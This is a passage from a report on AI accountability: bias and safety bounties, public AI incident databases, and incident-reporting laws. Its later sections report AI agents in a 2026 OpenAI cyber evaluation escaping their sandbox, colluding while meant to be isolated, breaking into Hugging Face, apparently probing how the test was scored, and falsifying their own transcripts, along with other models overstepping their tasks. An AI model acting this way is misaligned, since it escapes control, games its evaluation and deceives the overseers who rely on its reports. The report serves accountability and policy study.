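Nearly all of the gain came from the first two changes, a new model for men and a new model for women. Together these replaced the original model for everybody, so the gain mainly shows that the original was poor. The other 13 changes, for groups such as estate agents and office clerks, lowered the error rate by 0.3 percentage points in total, and none of them would have met a threshold of 0.005. The students also saw the results of every attempt on the test data, which the full scheme would not allow, so some of the small gains may be due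 to luck.

### The contests that followed

In January 2022 the Algorithmic Justice League published a study of whether bug bounties could be used to find harm caused by algorithms. Its researchers, who included Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, interviewed people who run bounties, reviewed the history of security disclosure and examined Twitter's contest. They found that a few companies already offered bounties for problems other than security flaws. Google and Facebook paid for reports of misused personal data, and the games company Rockstar paid for reports of errors in the software that flags players for cheating.

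The researchers mainly advised companies to treat a bounty as only one part of a larger process. A company needs staff who can assess a report and have the authority to act on it, or the report will change nothing. Security teams took years to develop this capacity, and most companies had nothing similar for bias. The researchers also wanted bounty programs to be welcoming to people from outside computer science, pay them fairly and guarantee some form of public disclosure.

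Kucenko and colleagues searched for bias bounties in November 2024 and found five organisations that had offered them, all in the United States:

| Organiser | Year | Task | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2021 | Find harms in the cropping model | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers, a non-profit | 2022 | Build a model that labels faces by skin tone, gender and age | $16,000 |
| US Department of Defense | 2024 | Find bias in a chatbot's answers | $24,000 |
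| Bugcrowd, a security platform | 2024 | Find bias in the models of paying clients | Set by the client |
| Humane Intelligence, a non-profit | 2024 | Three contests on different subjects | $9,900 to $10,000 each |

The Department of Defense came closest to Twitter's idea. For six weeks, anyone in the United States could question an openly available language model through a chat window, without writing code, and look for discrimination relevant to the armed forces. Keith Hoodlet, a security professional, won the $9,000 first prize. He found, among other things, that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. The department had announced a second bounty, but Kucenko and colleagues could find no information about it.

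Some of the other programmes were called bounties but mostly did not ask entrants to find faults in existing systems. Bias Buccaneers, founded by people who had run the Twitter contest, asked entrants to build a good classifier. Kucenko and colleagues found no published results, and the group's website was offline. Humane Intelligence, which Chowdhury leads, did ask for prompts that made language models produce harmful answers. It then ran a contest to detect extremist images and another, with the Indian Forest Service, to choose sites for planting trees. These later contests may well be useful, but an AI company learns little from them about its own product.

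Twitter was still the only company to have held a public bias bounty on its own AI. The market-research firm Forrester predicted that several large companies would offer them in 2022, and the UK government and NIST have recommended them. Companies had reasons to ignore the advice, because a bounty can look like an admission of bias and may reveal a fault that only an expensive rebuild can fix.

### Who does the work, and who sets the scope

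A contest involves a lot of unpaid work. About 25 of Twitter's entrants received nothing, and neither did the users who had first exposed the problem. Twitter replied, in effect, that people had been doing this work for free and that prizes were an improvement, which is true, but unpaid work is a low standard to compare against. Security bounties have the same problem. *Bounty Everything*, a study based on more than 40 interviews, warns against relying on vulnerable workers to repair vulnerable systems, according to SIWPS, an institute at Columbia University. The Department of Defense's simple partial remedy was to pay $250 to everyone who got through the qualifying round. After the three main prizes, its budget could cover 32 such payments.

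Open entry has not produced a wide range of winners either. Most had backgrounds in AI, engineering or other quantitative fields, even in contests that required no coding. People who have experienced a harm may be the best placed to recognise it, but reporting it can be risky for them. *Bound by the Bounty* (2023) describes a workshop where queer participants worried that entrants might have to reveal their identity or read abusive material. The participants also expected a company to pay little attention to a small group of users. Humane Intelligence's separate contests for beginners help with skills but do not address these risks.

 

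The company's control over what the bounty covers is probably the most damaging weakness. Kayser-Bril objected that Twitter had opened a fairly unimportant algorithm but not the ones that arrange the timeline and target advertisements. Any company offering a bounty can do the same. Bounty platforms are unlikely to object, because the companies are their customers and usually have the right to keep a report secret. Twitter, however, let its entrants publish.

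Outside researchers can instead test a product without an invitation, as Buolamwini and Gebru did for *Gender Shades*, but they then have no promise of safe harbour. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, argue for stronger legal protection for independent researchers. Their employer sells bounty programmes and would benefit from more of this research, but their argument is sound.

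### What AI companies pay for

Security-style bounties have become far more common in AI than bias bounties. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 168 (64%) had some channel for reporting security flaws, though not all of them paid for reports. Only 48 (18%) mentioned faults specific to AI.

Policies that addressed such faults more often covered those that resemble ordinary security flaws. Model theft was in scope in 90% of them and hidden instructions that hijack a model in 71%, compared with 45% for harmful output, 27% for getting around a model's safeguards and 17% for made-up answers. Piao and colleagues also examined 320 public incidents involving these companies and found that most concerned harmful output, which fewer than half of these policies covered.

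OpenAI's bounty programme, launched in April 2023, paid between $200 and $20,000 for security flaws and excluded complaints about what its models said. In 2025 the company raised the maximum to $100,000. Google's rules of October 2025 offered up to $20,000, before bonuses, for security flaws in its AI products and also excluded reports of harmful content.

Existing safety bounties concentrate on catastrophic misuse. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to invited researchers who found a general way around its models' safeguards in areas such as chemical and biological weapons. In one test of a new safeguard, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a general way around it. In a public challenge in February 2025, however, four participants passed every level and shared $55,000. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a similar finding on biological risks. It vetted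 applicants and required them to sign a confidentiality agreement.

These bounties avoid the difficulties that bias bounties ran into. The company writes a fixed list of questions that the model must refuse, so judges can easily tell whether an entrant has succeeded. Nobody disputes that helping with a biological weapon is a severe fault. Anthropic's payout for one challenge was also more than twice the largest prize fund in the 2025 survey of bias bounties.

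Bias bounties have survived mainly as occasional contests, while companies made security bounties routine and added a few for extreme risks. Part of the reason is technical, but incentives matter at least as much. A security flaw can cost a company its customers, whereas the people a biased model harms are often not customers, as Kayser-Bril pointed out, and regulators seldom force companies to act. Even the Algorithmic Justice League dropped the word "bounty" from the name of one of its projects. Its Algorithmic Vulnerability Bounty Project is now the *CRASH Project*, which looks for ways to pass each report of harm to someone who can act on it, such as a journalist, a lawyer or a community organiser.

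## Public databases of AI incidents

Bounties and audits usually cover one company's product, and the company often decides what outsiders learn from them. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues recommended that AI developers share more information about incidents, including through joint channels, so that the whole industry could learn from each failure. They recognized that few developers did so because a company that publishes its own failures bears the bad publicity alone, while its competitors benefit from the lesson.

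Public incident databases do not depend on companies to report incidents. Their editors collect what journalists, courts and researchers have published, so an entry rarely contains more than those sources could find out.

### From news story to numbered incident

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database (AIID), which McGregor developed with the Partnership on AI. It opened in November 2020 with more than 1,000 documents. Anyone can submit a "report", which is a published document such as a newspaper article or a court filing, and an editor then checks it. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five questions to ask:

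1. Did a specific event happen, and not just a trend or a general risk?
2. Did it involve an AI system, even if nobody knows which model?
3. Without that system, would the harm probably have happened in much the same way? (If so, the event does not qualify.)
4. Did the event harm or nearly harm someone or something, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

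If the event qualifies, the editor checks whether it already has an entry. Suppose a local newspaper reports that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance, and a regulator opens an inquiry a month later. The editor files the regulator's notice under the same incident number as the newspaper article. The editor gives a new event its own number, a cautious title, a description of about 500 characters, and tags for the system's developer, its user and those harmed. Many titles contain the word "reportedly" because the editors do not investigate whether the allegations are true.

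Incident 3 covers the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, after flight-control software had repeatedly pushed their noses down. The incident had 18 reports when the database launched. McGregor wanted several reports for each incident because people disagreed about how much to blame the technology or the humans. Different reports also use different words, which makes an incident easier to find in a search. He thought the number of reports could roughly measure public interest, and expected incident 3 to attract thousands.

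When Richards, Benn and Zilka downloaded the AI Incident Database in March 2025 for *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), no incident had more than 58 reports. Most submitters had contributed only one report, but a handful of people, mostly editors, had each submitted hundreds. The number of reports on an incident therefore depends heavily on how much time a few people spent on it.

Outside groups can add their own classifications to incidents in the AI Incident Database. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology sorts them by type of harm, separating tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. Another scheme records what the system was for, how it worked and what probably went wrong technically. By 2024 the first scheme covered 214 of the more than 750 incidents and the second covered 188, according to *Lessons for Editors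 of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024).

### What came from aviation and from computer security

The US National Transportation Safety Board keeps a public database of air accidents. Users can search the full text or filter by criteria such as location, weather, type of aircraft and phase of flight. McGregor adopted the searchable archive and the filters, as well as the aviation industry's interest in near misses. In aviation, a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but a fire that burns someone is an accident.

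The numbering came from computer security. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) gives each publicly known software flaw a permanent identifier, and had more than 141,000 entries in 2020. The list contains little analysis, but other organisations use its identifiers to make sure they mean the same flaw when they rate its severity or track repairs.

This division of labour suited the Partnership on AI because its members often disagreed. In 2018 they discussed endorsing a Google competition to reduce bias in image recognition, but could not agree on whether anyone should improve such systems for use on people. A database that only numbered the incidents would let a civil-rights group and a technology company classify the same event differently. At first the incidents had no titles, because McGregor expected the members to argue about what the titles should say.

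The aviation database gets its evidence from specialists who examine the flight data and human factors after an airline reports an accident, as it must. The AI Incident Database (AIID) had no such investigators. According to its *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant found the first entries by taking key words from two existing lists of links, searching Google and reading the promising results on the first three pages.

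The analogy with CVE is also incomplete because AI incidents are harder to reproduce than software flaws. A software flaw stays in the program until someone repairs it, so other engineers can reproduce it and check the entry. An AI incident is usually over by the time a database editor reads about it, and the company may have changed the model since.

### Incidents, issues and variants

By 2022 the AIID had more than 300 incidents and a growing backlog of reports about dangers that had not yet hurt anyone. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, therefore proposed three definitions:

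- An incident is an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated.
- An issue is an alleged harm by an AI system that has not yet happened or that nobody has detected.
- A variant is a further incident with the same causes, similar harm and the same system as a known one.

The first distinction comes from computer security, which treats a flaw in a web server separately from a leak of private data. Engineers should be able to repair the flaw before a leak occurs.

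One borderline case is the use of face recognition at Israeli military checkpoints. The AI Incident Database (AIID) had received at least nine reports about the system, but none described it misidentifying a Palestinian. An editor could argue that the system harms people's privacy merely by operating. But Palestinians might say that the checkpoint's human operators would do the same harm without it, in which case the event would not meet the requirement that AI made a difference. Under the 2022 definitions, the editor can record an issue now and create an incident if a misidentification becomes known.

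Any further misidentifications would be variants of the same incident. Without that category, an editor would have to write a full entry for every mistake, and a single system might make thousands. Each variant's identifier extends the incident's number, so that another country's database could refer to a specific variant without confusion.

The 2026 guide defines near harm more precisely. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, the event counts because something outside the system prevented an injury. It usually does not count if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. This keeps trivial events out, but it also means that engineers can learn little from the database about safeguards that worked.

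### Harm that is hard to count

The editors acknowledge that some cases do not fit their scheme. In the Netherlands, the authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly when the faulty algorithm came into use, and that the harm to the families has no clear end. They also see a tension between treating the scandal as one incident and treating each family's experience separately.

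The AIID records it as one incident. A graduation ceremony in Arizona where an AI system reportedly skipped or misread some students' names is also one incident, so counting entries gives the two equal weight.

Some harm is visible only in a large population. Incident 348 concerns a finding that YouTube recommended more content about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. The editors included it because of the possible damage to society, although it is hard to say that it harmed any particular viewer.

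Facts about an incident are often missing. News reports seldom specify which version of a model was running or how a company had set it up. Compulsory reporting would help, but Paeth and colleagues note that it could not recover a log that someone had destroyed. To account for missing facts, the technical classification scheme marks each cause as "known" or "potential", and other databases could do the same. People also disagree about how to classify the same incident. Georgetown's researchers found that better definitions and examples reduced this disagreement but did not remove it.

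### The AIAAIC repository and the OECD monitor

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository grew out of a list kept by Charlie Pownall, who works in reputation management. Like the AIID, it relies mainly on news coverage and on public submissions that editors review. Their counts are not independent, because Pownall's collection was one of those that helped to fill the AIID.

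The third database works very differently. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor in which software does nearly all the work. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

1. A commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. A small language model discards AI-related events that do not seem to involve harm or danger, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or neither.
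3. The models then classify the individual articles, and the most common answer decides what the event is.
4. Another model writes a title and a summary from three of the articles.
5. A model compares the summary with similar ones already in the monitor and merges any that match.

| | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the events | The public and editors | The public and editors | Software that scans the news |
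| Who decides what counts | Editors | Editors | Language models |
| What it covers | Harm and near harm, with issues kept separately | Incidents and controversies | Actual harm (incidents) and plausible future harm (hazards) |
| Size | Incident numbers up to 1618 by the end of July 2026 | More than 850 entries in 2022 | About 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 |

The OECD's figure is more than ten times the AIID's, but much of the difference comes from their different criteria for inclusion. The front page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed 17 entries for 12 to 14 September 2026. Eight were hazards, all of them warnings, worries or plans rather than events that had nearly hurt someone. One was a warning about espionage from China's minister of state security. Two others were separate entries for the same news, that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted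 to slow AI development.

The definitions also differ in ways that affect the count:

| Event | Under the AIID's rules | Under the OECD's definitions or practice |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's test cars run red lights without hitting anyone | Incident | Hazard |
| Researchers show that AI tools can match voters in Georgia, US, to their ballots | Issue | Incident |
| Iowa decides how to spend money from a settlement with Meta over harm to teenagers | Later development in an existing incident | New incident |

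Because it is automated, the monitor can process far more news, from more places, than a few editors could read, and it applies the same instructions every day. But it collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles may appear as separate events. The monitor also does not check whether the articles are accurate.

Common standards would make the figures easier to compare. The OECD has published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) and is developing a form for submitting incidents directly. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has tested using language models to reclassify old incidents and combine datasets that used different categories. This could make the categories of existing entries consistent, but it cannot add events that a database never accepted. Agreeing on vocabulary is also slow. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues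 expected to align the AIID's "issues" with the OECD's "hazards", but the October 2026 guide still uses "issues".

### Why the counts do not show whether AI is getting safer

According to McGregor, deaths per passenger mile in commercial aviation have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Analysts can calculate this rate because airlines record their flights and passengers.

No comparable record exists for AI. Suppose that a database gains twice as many incidents in one year as in the year before, while people use AI three times as much:

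| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 200 | 400 | +100% |
| Uses of AI | 100 million | 300 million | +200% |
| Recorded incidents per million uses | 2.0 | 1.3 | −33% |

The count has doubled, but the risk per use has fallen by a third, so the higher total doesn't show that the systems have become more dangerous. The total still matters because twice as many people may need help or compensation.

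Changes in news coverage can distort the count even more. If journalists covered one incident in ten in the first year and one in four in the second, the recorded count could double from 200 to 400 while the actual number of incidents fell from 2,000 to 1,600.

These problems affect often-quoted figures. Stanford's AI Index, which takes its numbers from the AIID, gave 233 incidents for 2024. TechRound reports that the news site Cybernews found 346 for 2025. That is an increase of 48%, but if AI use grew by more than half in 2025, the number of incidents per use fell. Even the increase is uncertain, because editors keep adding old events. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the figures for past years can change.

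The editors' choices also affect the numbers. The AIID added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, compared with 108 from November 2025 to January 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that some of the new entries came from a deliberate search of news from Kosovo, where he had noticed manipulated videos around an election. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. The search improved the database, since few outsiders would otherwise have heard of these events, but Kosovo's share of the new entries is not a reliable measure of its share of AI incidents worldwide.

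The same batch has at least six entries about Waymo's robotaxis and two about its competitor Zoox's. If Waymo's cars had driven ten times as far, Zoox would have more than three times as many entries per mile. A robotaxi company can count miles, but it is harder to decide what to count for a chatbot, because a conversation about suicide carries more risk than one about a recipe.

According to the OECD's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. However, that share can fall because AI became safer, because companies announced more products, or because journalists lost interest in deepfakes.

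Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as safety rates without a measure of how much the systems are used. They also expect wealthy countries, famous companies and English-language news to be over-represented, while harm inside private organisations often goes unreported. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, from a NIST workshop in May 2026, Turri (2026) suggested linking incident reports to the public registers of AI systems that some governments keep. Researchers could then see how many registered systems had no reported incidents, but still not how often people used those systems.

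### Who uses the databases

Researchers are the most visible users. They have used AIID entries to study software bugs and to sort AI failures into types. One group used the database to teach a university course on machine learning. Afterwards, the students understood AI harm better and felt more strongly that it was urgent.

McGregor designed the AIID mainly to help people who build products avoid mistakes, but the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which applies its own categories to the AIID's incidents, classes 51% of them as intentional. In these incidents, someone used AI to do harm on purpose, often in a scam. A report of a cloned voice used to defraud a grandmother is more useful to a bank or a legislator than to an engineer, who may learn nothing about how to improve a voice generator because it worked as intended.

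Bodies that write definitions and standards also use this work. The people who run the AIID advised the OECD group that defined "AI incident", and their own 2022 definitions drew partly on that group's discussions.

Large accounting firms, consultancies and law firms asked to collaborate with the AI Incident Database before it launched. More recently, the project announced a one-year trial partnership with a few safety and compliance organisations, led by the company Trustible, to find steadier funding. Partners get early access to the data and a say in how the database develops. The editors will need to make sure that partners do not influence which incidents are accepted.

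It is much harder to show that an entry has changed a product. Neither the 2020 paper nor the editors' 2024 review names a company that altered a product because of an entry. The 2020 paper describes two hypothetical cases. In one, a social network that plans to add automatic translation finds the case of a man whom police arrested after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them", and decides to label translated text clearly. In the other, a maker of self-driving cars reads about a Chinese system that accused a woman of jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus, and adds such pictures to its tests.

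Critics argue that news reports lack the technical detail developers need to avoid repeating a mistake. Richards and colleagues agree, and accept that the AIID has fallen short of its original purpose. Carl Macrae identified 24 sources of risk in the Uber crash in Tempe, but he had the reports of official investigators, which don't exist for most AI incidents. The objection applies less to simple failures. An engineer can learn that a camera may mistake a picture of a person for a real person without knowing how the Chinese system worked.

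### What companies do after an incident

In 2023 the AIID's editors began to mark official responses from the companies involved, hoping that these would supply the missing detail. Richards and colleagues found responses for only 48 of 962 incidents, and for only 5.8% of those added since the effort began.

They also compared incidents that drew a response with similar ones that did not. Many incidents led to little or no formal response even though a large technology company was publicly known to have both built and run the system. The strongest demands for action and new laws followed incidents with no known developer or user, mostly deepfakes. Organisations harmed by AI also seemed to get more substantial responses than individuals did, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post.

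These patterns are tentative because they are based on only 48 cases. The figures also omit fixes that companies made quietly and responses that nobody submitted to the database. They are therefore better evidence that companies rarely explain themselves in public than that companies rarely act.

Later studies will have trouble repeating the comparison. Richards and colleagues counted a response only if it came from someone allegedly responsible for the system. The 2026 guide also counts actions by others, such as a regulator's fine or a court order, so the response rate could rise even if companies respond no more often.

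## Incident reports by developers and independent investigation

In aviation, airlines must report accidents, pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence, and an agency that neither regulates nor punishes anyone investigates crashes. People in the industry therefore don't have to rely on news reports to learn about failures. Governments have begun to require incident reports for AI too, but they have done much less to set up confidential reporting and independent investigation.

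### How aviation divides the work

In the United States, an airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately after an accident. The board determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but only regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can write rules or impose fines. Congress made the board fully independent in 1974 because its investigators sometimes have to criticise government regulators. Engineers from the airline and the manufacturer help to establish the facts, since they know the aircraft best, but the companies' lawyers and insurers may not take part. Nobody may use the board's final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although lawyers can use many of the facts behind it.

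Confidential reporting began after another accident in 1974, when an airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A crew from a different airline had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The FAA then invited pilots to report such mistakes. Many hesitated to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports.

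NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives about 100,000 reports a year. Analysts remove the names and add many of the reports to a public database. In return, the FAA waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents, and the FAA can still put the violation on record.

Even this system can fail if the regulator does not act on what it learns. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Skores (2026), in *One year later, NTSB looks to determine cause of DC midair collision*, quotes a board member saying the NTSB was not there "to place blame on any individual or any organization". The board still severely criticized the FAA, according to AP's *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings*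 (2026). The FAA had not moved the helicopter route after a very similar near miss in 2013, and in 2023 it refused a supervisor's request to reduce traffic at the airport. Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) reports a more basic problem in other countries, where national agencies do not publish enough accident reports for others to learn from.

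### What companies must report

The table shows the main compulsory reports for AI as of early December 2026. A "frontier developer" is a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which only the largest models need.

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Who reads it | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash order, 2021, amended 2025 | Makers and operators of cars with automated driving or advanced driver assistance | Crashes soon after the system was in use | Five days for serious crashes; monthly for many lesser ones | The road-safety regulator | Yes, but companies can withhold some details |
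| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Sellers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authorities | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under the code | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office | No duty to publish |
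| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Yearly anonymous summary |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | The same four kinds | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report from that office |

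#### Automated cars

The crash order most closely resembles aviation's accident reports. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued it in June 2021. A company must report a serious crash if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand, whether or not the system caused the crash. This is a good trigger because the company doesn't have to work out the cause before it reports.

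The order has also been enforced. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. The company paid a $1.5 million penalty in 2024 and later agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report.

In 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order, giving companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes and no longer requiring reports of some minor ones. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep their descriptions of a crash confidential. Tesla did this for years, so outsiders could count its crashes but learn little about how they happened. The NTSB can investigate the most important crashes itself, as it did after Uber's crash in Tempe, so automated cars already have an independent investigator, unlike chatbots and hiring software.

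#### The European duties

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers harm that a system causes indirectly. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives the example of software that analyses a patient's results wrongly. If a doctor relies on the analysis and the patient is harmed, the seller must report the harm, even though a human made the final decision. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* objects that the draft guidance assumes a single failure in a single system, but harm can also build up when several systems interact.

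Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, the duty to report serious incidents. But the duty concerns high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the main rules for those systems, so Article 73 will probably produce few reports before December 2027.

The duty to report incidents involving general-purpose models already applies. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had mandatory incident reporting for such models in July 2025.

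#### California and New York

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain that SB 53 was meant to give the state evidence about AI risks before it wrote stricter rules. But the definition of a critical safety incident excludes most of the events that would provide such evidence. It covers:

1. theft of a model's weights (the learned values that make it work), or tampering with them, if someone dies or is injured as a result;
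2. loss of control over a model, if someone dies or is injured;
3. a catastrophe, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage;
4. a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

*Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, by the research group LawAI, points out that under SB 53 a foreign state could steal a model's weights without the developer having to report it. If an incident does qualify, the developer has to report only when it happened, why it qualifies and whether the company was using the model internally, along with a "short and plain" description. The law gives the state no power to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up.

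New York's deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that this period begins once a developer has good reason to believe that a critical safety incident occurred, so the developer cannot wait to finish its own investigation. A large developer that fails to report can be penalized up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation. The state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law in November 2026. New York defines a critical safety incident as California does, so it will receive earlier reports of the same few events.

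### The Hugging Face break-in

The main test of these laws so far came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 July | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, after the incident had begun |
| 11–13 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face |
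| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it |
| 20 July | OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI said so publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports |

OpenAI came forward quickly, the day after it made the connection, but Hugging Face had already detected and announced the attack. The case therefore cannot show whether OpenAI would have found or disclosed the break-in if Hugging Face had not noticed it.

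#### Did OpenAI have to report it?

California officials said that the incident fell below their threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth category could apply. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, but they may also just have used every available means to do the task. The test was not designed to provoke deception, which counts in favour of reporting. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which a developer can rarely know without a thorough investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that this condition requires developers to already have the information that a report is supposed to produce.

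California's law also covers only models above the computing threshold. LawAI notes that public data do not show whether the unreleased model that did most of the damage was above it.

OpenAI did notify the AI Office in Brussels, but its duty to do so was less clear than this suggests. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, go through the argument:

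1. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The break-in damaged none.
2. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, and one of their examples is a model that copies itself out of a secure environment. A model can therefore be the attacker as well as the target.
3. Those guidelines do not bind the courts, and the code of practice is voluntary, although OpenAI has signed it.
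4. The Act mainly covers models on the EU market. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and its release probably brought the incident within the Act.

OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting if all the models involved had been unreleased. MLex (2026) describes a related dispute over whether the Act's exemption for research and testing still applies when a model escapes from a test and affects real systems.

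#### What the August reports added

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and let outsiders investigate. METR studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may misbehave, published its own report on the same day.

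METR's investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. In July, Arnold and Llerena, like many others, understood that the agents had broken in to get the answers to the test. METR concluded that the agents' main purpose seemed to be to find out how the test was scored. This matters to other developers because hiding the answers alone might not address the real cause.

This is good evidence for letting outsiders investigate, but METR and Redwood could do so only because OpenAI agreed. GovAI describes the investigations as limited and says they left important questions open. Arnold and Llerena had listed many such questions in July, including how secure the test environment was and what instructions and rewards the agents had received. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, objected to the word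 "rogue" because she thought people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward for a task the models had been told to do. Whether she was right depends on the same facts, and an investigator would need the company's training and test records to establish them.

According to Bastians and Herbosch, some agents falsified their own transcripts, so an investigator would have to compare the transcripts with logs that the agents could not change.

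### The Australian health portal and other late discoveries

Arnold and Llerena had also asked whether similar incidents had happened before. Two earlier ones have since become known. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded a public software registry with packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. On 18 June an OpenAI model gained access to an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

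OpenAI learned of the Australian access in August, and told the government about it on 10 September, 12 weeks after it occurred. The company therefore took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. New York's law will allow 72 hours and the EU's code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, though neither required OpenAI to tell Australia.

Unlike Hugging Face, the Australian government apparently learned of the access from OpenAI, which had no public announcement to respond to. The two cases suggest that voluntary disclosure comes faster when the victim already knows about the access and needs the disclosure least. The government could examine its own servers, but OpenAI, a foreign company, held the evidence about what the model had been told to do.

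Bastians and Herbosch write that OpenAI did not report the May incident to the AI Office and has not said whether it reported the Australian one.

OpenAI is not the only company to discover such events late. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes two cases that Anthropic disclosed in October:

- A model that should have filled in a practice copy of a US government form used the real website instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the State Department processed none of them.
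- A model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October.

In Philadelphia, nearly all of the delay came before the company learned of the incident. Reporting deadlines for AI developers generally start when a company learns of an incident, so a deadline like that would not have shortened this part of the delay. A company that monitors its models badly may also have fewer incidents to report. LawAI therefore wants California to require companies to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, as well as to report the ones they notice.

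### Confidential reports of near misses

In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the two main definitions. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's policies or controls. A "control near-miss" is an event that stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. If an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving, the event does not count as a control incident.

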